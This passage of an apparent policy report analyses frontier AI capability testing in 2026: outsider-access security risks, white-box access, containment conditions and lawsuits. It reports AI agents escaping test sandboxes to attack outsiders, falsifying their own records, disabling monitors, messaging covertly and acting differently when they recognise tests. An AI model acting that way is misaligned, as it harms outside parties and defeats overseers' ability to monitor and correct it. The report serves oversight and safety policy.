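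The public record also favours decisions that a company is willing to announce. A test that leads to a delay or a restriction makes news, but outsiders may never hear about a reassuring result that persuades a company to drop a precaution. Three changed decisions therefore cannot provide an estimate of *r*, because nobody outside the companies knows how many results changed nothing or made a developer less careful.

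Test results are becoming harder for outsiders to judge. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said the company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Anthropic admits that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgement. It also discovered mistakes late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. As scores become less informative, a developer has more room to reach the conclusion that suits it.

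Companies could make this record much more informative with little effort. Before a test, a company could give an outside body its planned release date, the safeguards it intends to use and the results that would make it change either. Outsiders could later compare the plan with what the company did. They still would not know how much harm a change prevented, but they could see how often tests changed a decision and in which direction.

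## The security risk of letting outsiders test

Outside testers can check a developer's claims about a model only if the developer gives them access. But each tester with access adds another way somebody could steal, tamper with or misuse the model. This danger comes mainly from people, unlike the incidents of July 2026, in which the agents did the damage.

Outside testing seems to have led to a security breach in April. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced that it would keep the model from the public. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's login with details from a data breach at another company to work out where the model was. Fortune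 (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group still had access more than two weeks later. It had apparently avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

### The RUSI study

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, had already set up a task force on this kind of risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) published its findings in May as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Task force members and other specialists then reviewed drafts.

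Google sponsored the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* page lists members from Google and Google DeepMind as well as from METR, Irregular and FAR.AI. Developers have a reason to stress the danger of letting outsiders in, and testers have a reason to play it down, so including both groups offers some protection against bias. However, few participants had anything to gain from concluding that outside testing should stop.

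The study covers access to closed models by testing companies and independent researchers, not by regulators. It focuses on deliberate attacks and human mistakes and mostly leaves out models that misbehave on their own, so it hardly addresses cases like the one two months later, when an agent attacked strangers from a tester's sandbox.

The study's main product is a matrix that pairs kinds of access with kinds of threat. The printed matrix has eight rows, although the summary lists six types of access and a later chapter lists seven. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps the attacker appreciably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly.

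The row for write access covers permission to change the model's internal workings, for instance by training it further or altering its safety controls. Testers need some of this access to fine-tune a model, which can reveal abilities that prompts alone would miss.

| Threat | What it means | Rating for write access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody gets a working copy | Medium | A thief could take a version with its safety training already removed |
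| Capability reconstruction | Somebody learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Not applicable | None given |
| Model manipulation | Somebody changes the model so that it no longer behaves as the developer intended | High | An attacker could plant hidden behaviour or remove safety controls |
| Safety bypass | Somebody gets round the safety controls | High | Further training can undo safety training |
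| Weaponisation | Somebody uses the model to do real harm | High | An attacker could trigger the hidden behaviour |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Medium | Experimental changes could have effects that nobody foresaw |
| Credential compromise | Somebody obtains a tester's login | Medium | The login could open the way to more privileged access |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period | High | Somebody could go on making unauthorised changes |

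No other row has as many high ratings. Hurel and colleagues place sending prompts and reading answers among the least risky kinds of access. They still rate the risk of safety bypass as high, and the risk of theft as medium because a rival can train a copy of the model on enough of its answers.

The ratings describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how often attacks happen. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. The matrix therefore cannot be used to estimate *a*, the chance of an accident in the break-even rule.

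The rows are also rather broad. Testers who fine-tune a separate copy in a locked environment can't alter the version that customers use, yet they fall in the same row as somebody who can. There is also no separate row for a model with its safeguards off. Testers can use such a model through ordinary prompts, but a stolen login to it would be far more useful to a criminal than a login to the public version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a model for help with a cyberattack.

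Hurel and colleagues list precautions for every threat in the matrix except model manipulation. These include logins that expire automatically, environments from which nobody can export data, and contracts that require testers to destroy what they hold. Expiring logins might not have stopped the group that got into Mythos Preview, since one member apparently had current access through work. Staff screening and monitoring for unusual use, which are also on the list, would have been more likely to stop the group.

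The study recommends protections fitted to each kind of test instead of "a blanket restriction", and warns that limited access can prevent testers from finding risks at all. The first recommendation on RUSI's summary page for the study is more strongly worded: "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". Press coverage can still give the impression that the study is a case against outside testing. One headline was Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, which went on to mention state-sponsored hackers.

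### What testers cannot see from outside

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads the model's answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there.

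Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are no longer enough to detect models that might escape human control. The difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which a tester who can only send prompts can't do. The rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed its remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

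A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview's activations, the internal values it computes as it works. Anthropic found signs of unspoken recognition 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being tested only 0.8% of the time. A tester who had only the written reasoning would have missed most of this.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning and activations, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to fine-tuning. If a developer has a way to suppress a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested, outsiders should get an equivalent. More generally, they should have whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

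Apollo Research earns its income from such evaluations, but its evidence is specific, and its argument is strong for tests of conduct. The argument is weaker for tests of hacking skill, where it matters less whether the model recognises the test. Access to activations would help most when a model fails and the tester suspects it failed on purpose. For most hacking tests, permission to fine-tune and a version without safeguards would probably help more.

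Several of these requests fall in the most dangerous row of RUSI's matrix, since fine-tuning a model and suppressing its recognition of tests both involve changing how it works inside. Apollo Research expects isolated test environments to make this safe, but leaves the technical details to be worked out. Charnock and colleagues are also optimistic, pointing to industries where auditors routinely handle secrets under escort or with temporary accounts. But they concede that some of the most promising tools for letting outsiders examine a model without seeing its secrets need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. It is reasonable to expect that deep access can be secure, but nobody has yet demonstrated this widely.

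There is less disagreement about whether outside testers need deeper access. According to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, participants at a RUSI event in May agreed that the access once considered sufficient no longer is, and that access should deepen in proportion to the purpose of each test and the risk.

### Too little time and computing

Testers also complain about limits that have little to do with security. They told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2025 Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although AISI had estimated that even a standard round of testing takes one to two weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders rarely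 get a model more than a few weeks before launch.

A cap on tokens per minute can make a good test impossible. AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks allows five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a full run could use 17.75 billion tokens. At an illustrative cap of 2 million tokens a minute, that would take about six days, or more than 18 if three testers shared the connection equally. A tester with only a week would then have to drop tasks or allow fewer tokens per attempt, and a test with fewer tokens would miss the long attacks that matter most.

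Harder tests also cost more to build. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a tougher version of a well-known hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would have shifted the cost and the danger to the software's owners.

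Caps and short deadlines offer a little protection, since they make it harder to copy a model through mass questioning and leave less time to misuse a login. But longer access also takes up developers' staff time and can delay a release, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that the short deadlines, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seem to follow from testers' dependence on companies' goodwill. A developer may have a good security reason to refuse access to the weights, but it is harder to find one for giving an approved tester four days instead of fourteen.

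### When deeper access is worth the risk

In the break-even rule, deeper access raises *r*, the chance that a test finds the ability and changes a decision. It also lowers *f*, the chance that a falsely reassuring result leads the developer to drop a precaution. But it makes theft or tampering more likely.

Suppose, as before, that the chance of the dangerous ability is 0.1 and the harm at stake is 1,000, and that a theft would do 500 in harm. A shallow test with *r* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1 has a benefit of 20. If it carries a 1% chance of theft, the expected loss is 5, leaving 15. A deep test with *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05 has a benefit of 45. If it carries a 4% chance of theft, the expected loss is 20, leaving 25. The deep test is therefore better, and remains so until its chance of theft exceeds 6%. These figures are invented and ignore the other drawbacks of testing, but they show that the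 loss from weak findings can be greater than the loss from a modest security risk.

The calculation changes when many testers have deep access. Five testers, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a theft, create about an 18% chance of at least one theft and an expected loss of about 92. In this example, no amount of testing could gain more than 100. A developer would do better to give deep access to one or two testers with strong security and shallower access to the rest.

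### Four ways to arrange the testing

| Who tests | Security | Independence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | No outsider has access, but employees can still steal or misuse the model | Lowest | Greatest |
| A contractor | Adds another company's staff, logins and test systems | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows, often only prompts |
| A government institute | Also adds staff and systems, in an organisation more used to handling secrets | The developer doesn't control it, but usually decides whether to give it access | Often greater than for other outsiders |
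| Evaluators embedded in the company | The model can stay on the developer's premises, but evaluators may leave with knowledge of it | Depends on who pays and who controls publication | Potentially close to an employee's |

Keeping outsiders away doesn't make a test secure. OpenAI itself ran the test that reached Hugging Face, and American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about its AI computing systems. A developer testing alone may also miss things, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for using outside testers.

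A contractor can bring specialist skill, but the developer has to trust the contractor's security. The Mythos Preview login and Irregular's misconfigured environments are examples of what can go wrong. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest.

Government institutes can draw on national security information that other testers lack, according to the think tank CEPA. They can also find flaws that the developer missed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attack that used them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped the center's team understand the system.

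An institute can still run a test badly, as AISI did in July. Governments also have an interest in powerful hacking tools, and the US National Security Agency reportedly had access to Mythos Preview in April. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a few officials may end up deciding who gets access, using criteria that nobody else can see. It adds that developers are reluctant to give access to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. As a result, the AI Office may have the most difficulty getting test results, even though it has more power than any other official body to act on a bad one.

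Embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit, offer the most direct way to reconcile deep testing with security. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a trial between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They worked under escort on OpenAI devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

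The arrangement allowed in-depth testing and was fairly secure, but the public learned little from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators published a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

In November OpenAI agreed terms with four organisations for longer assessments. They can see some of the material its own researchers use, including source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the conditions for Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.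 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

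Outside evaluators can learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A company has to protect its secrets from people who may later work with a rival, but rules that do this can also discourage staff from reporting a danger.

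Payment is another weak point. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published a letter opposing such additional commercial ties.

Some restrictions on embedded evaluators do not improve security. In their August review of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues could mark where OpenAI had removed something important, but in the monitoring trial, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Noting that a passage is missing, with a general reason, would give a thief almost nothing useful and would help readers judge how far to trust the rest.

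## Who asks for a halt, who asks for conditions, and what the rules say

After the incidents of July 2026, companies suspended hacking tests, a state sued over one, and governments published advice on running them safely. Some of these responses would change testing far more than others, but most are based on the assumption that it will continue.

### Where critics and defenders stand

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him on OpenAI's "failure to adequately secure and monitor" its tests, which is an objection to poor containment. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that he also criticises the company for deliberately removing protections from its models during experiments and training, which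 comes close to opposing the practice of testing models without safeguards.

Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published proposals to require more testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to undergo independent safety tests at every stage of training, development and deployment, and have verified ways to contain and shut down their models. Suing over one test while requiring many others is consistent only if testers contain the new ones much better.

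Other critics complain that outside testers see too little. AISI could not properly check the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) praises companies for letting outsiders test models before release, but argues that relying on a company's word is no longer acceptable when models endanger national security.

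Some of the doubt about test results comes from developers. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic published a paper on 13 November about gaps in current methods. Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Like most people who distrust the existing tests, Anthropic wants more rigorous ones.

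California has recently passed two laws that bear on who may test AI models. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the models, and the other creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both could help screen testers without leaving the choice entirely to the company whose model they examine.

Two of the main defenders of testing have an interest in its continuing. In response to the incidents at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to "preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation" while testers improved their practices. OpenAI needs test results to apply its safety policy. Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular sells tests, wrote that the models had done what the tests required. The New York Times quotes his explanation that "the AI models are getting really good".

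None of these people or organisations asks for a permanent end to capability tests. Lawrence Chan's doubt that anyone can contain the most capable models comes closest to an argument for one, but he complained to Axios that testers had too little time and access.

### Halts and restarts

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. It decides separately whether each kind of work can restart, including less risky hacking tests, and sets limits on the environment, the network and the instructions.

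OpenAI also redesigned the environment so that risky code has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. The code is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly through another service, as agents did in July. For particular tasks, it can use a centrally controlled service that supplies web content.

OpenAI's August report gives no date for ExploitGym's return. The September system card for Astra includes a test of conduct built on ExploitGym tasks, but this does not show whether the original capability test has resumed. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability with other tests, so it still had evidence after suspending the original.

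Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July, when it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had relied largely on a single protection, the configuration of the test environment. Before restarting, it made three changes:

- It added a classifier that watches for a model probing its environment or unexpectedly getting online. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.
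- It searched the records of its recent internal tests. In tests run with its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something forbidden, but it did find mistakes in the configuration that models had used.
- It moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and set unreleased models to work looking for weaknesses in them.

By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed internal and external hacking tests, so the halt lasted less than six weeks. It had also paused some of its riskier training, part of which was still on hold. Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did, and METR's outside review had not begun. Restarting then was reasonable only if the new containment would work even if a model behaved badly.

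Irregular also paused the affected tests and added safeguards. AISI ended its July runs. In December it published results from Zero Energy, a range where it no longer used the open connection but still removed the filters.

These halts show that companies and AISI were willing to stop for repairs. They are weak evidence of how long anyone would wait if the repairs proved difficult or a competitor were about to release a similar model.

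### Six conditions for a safer test

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have each published conditions for running such tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the joint work of the US standards institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. It appeared on 16 October and covers training as well as testing. (The agencies write "super intelligence" where most people would write "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to a recent executive order.)

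Between them, these organisations recommend six main conditions. Each would have helped with at least one of the incidents in 2026.

| Condition | Incident it might have prevented or limited | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated network, checked before the test | The break-ins from Irregular's environments, which Anthropic wrongly believed were offline | A weaker model may fail only because it cannot fetch a tool |
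| Independent layers of protection | The Hugging Face attack, in which one shared service gave agents a way out | Engineering work and slower research |
| Live monitoring | AISI's July test, in which an agent acted against outsiders for three days before an alarm | Computing, staff time and false alarms |
| A rule for stopping | OpenAI's run of 27 June, which staff allowed to continue | Lost results when an alarm proves false |
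| Complete records that agents cannot alter | The Hugging Face attack, in which some agents falsified their own records | Storage, and more sensitive material to guard |
| Prompt disclosure | A break-in at Australian government websites, which OpenAI reported to Australia 84 days later | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to run those tests offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself. Testers can ask for internet access, but Anthropic will first review with them whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the exercise.

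Anthropic also wants the model to attack the sandbox before the real test begins. The model should work under close human supervision and without internet access, preferably inside a second, outer sandbox, and should stop and report if it gets out. This is itself a hacking test on a model of uncertain ability, and it would be dangerous if the outer sandbox also failed, but it is a better way to find a hole than launching thousands of unsupervised runs. A model that deliberately held back would make the sandbox look safer than it was.

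A second layer of protection adds less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of two layers has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both layers fail 0.25% of the time. If half the failures of the first layer also defeat the second, both fail 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. A shared service that connects to everything can create this kind of common weakness.

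**Monitoring.** OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The US agencies recommend making monitors and logs inaccessible to agents and treating anything an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor.

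A monitor also needs to be told the limits of the exercise, because attacks are normal in a hacking test. Anthropic tells testers to state these limits in every prompt and to phrase them as instructions, which takes almost no effort. If somebody has left a connection open, "you do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it sees is real, but "You should not access the internet" still applies.

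**Stopping.** OpenAI now sends its most severe alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, which was to carry on. But less than a month after publishing the rule, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert that an agent had got round a network control. OpenAI was also developing a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, which would depend less on staff following the rule.

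According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the US agencies advise keeping the model's weights, its intermediate versions and the actions that safeguards rejected, to the extent that an investigation needs them. Outside investigators could then rerun the events under different conditions, which METR and Redwood Research could not do after the Hugging Face attack. But someone could steal a stored model that its developer already knows is dangerous.

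The agencies also recommend that people verify the main facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. The reviewers of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, so a cross-check by models from a different family might have made their findings more reliable.

**Disclosure.** In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga lists long delays in detecting and confirming AI incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May break-in by its Gemini model. Prompt disclosure depends on good monitoring. A duty to disclose quickly would not have shortened the first delay, because Anthropic did not know what had happened.

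AISI was faster, telling OpenAI about its incident on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs, and publishing an account the next day. There is also good evidence that disclosure helps other testers, since OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own break-ins.

### The cost of allowing only solvable tasks

Anthropic adds a requirement to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks played a part in the Hugging Face attack, which is a strong reason to do so.

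The requirement is harder to meet for the most difficult tasks. Testers need tasks that current models cannot do, or they will not notice when a later model improves. If they drop every unsolved task, they lose the part of the test most likely to reveal a new ability. A better approach is to use tasks for which the designer already has a working solution. This takes more work because somebody has to solve each task first, and few people can solve the hardest hacking tasks.

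Testers could also let an agent give up without penalty, a precaution that Anthropic's replays suggest. The agent might then give up early on difficult but possible tasks and score lower, so testers would need to compare results with and without this permission.

### Rules that require tests

The European Union has the broadest binding duty to test. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. A voluntary code of practice describes how a company can comply, including by using outside evaluators.

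These duties mainly concern what a company learns about its model and how it protects people from that model. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear how the Act would apply when a supposedly closed test of such a model reaches real companies.

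In August, the White House finalised a voluntary federal framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The framework at first exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, cites a report that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they reached the frontier.

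Extending the framework in this way would add relatively little danger, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can already run it without the developer's filters. The tests would also be useful because, according to the newsletter, open models often come without comparable safety testing. But the newsletter also describes pressure from both parties for a public framework. Without a public text, outsiders cannot check whether the government sets conditions for containing the tests.

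OpenAI and other companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to independent assessment of their safety controls. OpenAI presents its November agreements with four outside organisations as partly fulfilling it. ITPro describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice.
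- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of model conduct.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Of the four assignments, METR's work on monitoring is the most relevant to preventing another escape. But as OpenAI describes them, none is mainly about whether its hacking tests are properly contained. An assessor assigned to examine containment could check the sandbox before a test, when the check would be most useful.

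Australia may go further. Mills reports in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (2026) that a proposed law would require independent evaluations of frontier AI companies and rapid reporting of incidents to the government. Parliament had not passed the law by early November.

### Rules about the test itself

The US agencies' key practices directly address the safety of a test. They introduce the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's limits, even implicit ones. The actions of AISI's agents would probably meet this definition, even though AISI had not told them exactly how they could use the internet.

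The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The agents' message board in May and the suspicious traffic of 27 June would probably have qualified at least as near-misses. The practices would have encouraged OpenAI to report them to the government before the attack on Hugging Face.

According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend that before a restart the operator should repair any flaws the agent used, check that every monitor and shutdown mechanism works, and replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. They also recommend that senior staff document the remaining risk they are accepting. If OpenAI had replayed the earlier activity before resuming its hacking tests on 7 July, it might have seen that agents could still use the package service to exchange messages.

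The advice is voluntary, but the lawyers who wrote the summary expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If they are right, a company that ignores the advice could find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the agencies address only the organisations that build, test or deploy agents, and overlook the victims. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outsider. His company sells security services to potential victims, so he stands to gain from this argument. But the objection is reasonable, because a company that doesn't know about a test cannot prepare for it as the tester can.

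According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on computer security incidents to cover AI. It may add a section on harm from misuse and malfunction, which can occur without a security breach.

California could turn some of this into binding law. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain critical incidents. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If legislators pass them, Newsom's November proposals would add state-set minimum standards, a wider duty to report incidents, and the power to order a shutdown.

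A shutdown power would be most useful when a company knows something has gone wrong and hesitates to act. It would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not know it was responsible until a week after the intrusion ended.

### Who pays for the damage

None of these test schemes settles who must compensate an outsider when an agent escapes from a test. The US agencies ask companies to notify victims and share information with them. Contracts can divide the cost between a developer and its testers, but a company like Hugging Face is not a party to those contracts and would have to rely on more general law.

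Bonta's lawsuit is an early test of that approach. He alleges that OpenAI violated California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. He also brings a public nuisance claim, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A court may therefore have to make a comparison much like the break-even rule, with outsiders' losses included.

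According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared in November.

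The penalties Bonta seeks are small for a company of OpenAI's size. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. His other requests are more likely to change OpenAI's behaviour. He wants the court to order new practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

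Liability would give developers a reason to count outsiders' losses when deciding whether to run a test. But by itself it could discourage useful tests, because much of the benefit goes to the public. In the first example of the break-even rule, a test had a benefit of 50, an expected accident loss of 5 and other costs of 5. Suppose the developer receives only 7 of the benefit. If outsiders bear the accident loss, the developer pays 5 and runs the test. If the developer must also pay for accidents, its expected cost rises to 10 and it has no financial reason to test, even though the total benefit exceeds the total cost by 40. A legal duty to test would prevent this, so the two kinds of rule work better together.

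The next Congress may consider at least part of such a system. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that after large Democratic gains in the November election, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who favours stronger regulation, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might attract that much support.

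A reporting law would make the chance of an accident easier to estimate, especially if companies also had to report how many tests they ran. Without that number, a rise in reported incidents could mean that tests had become more dangerous or only that companies were running more of them.
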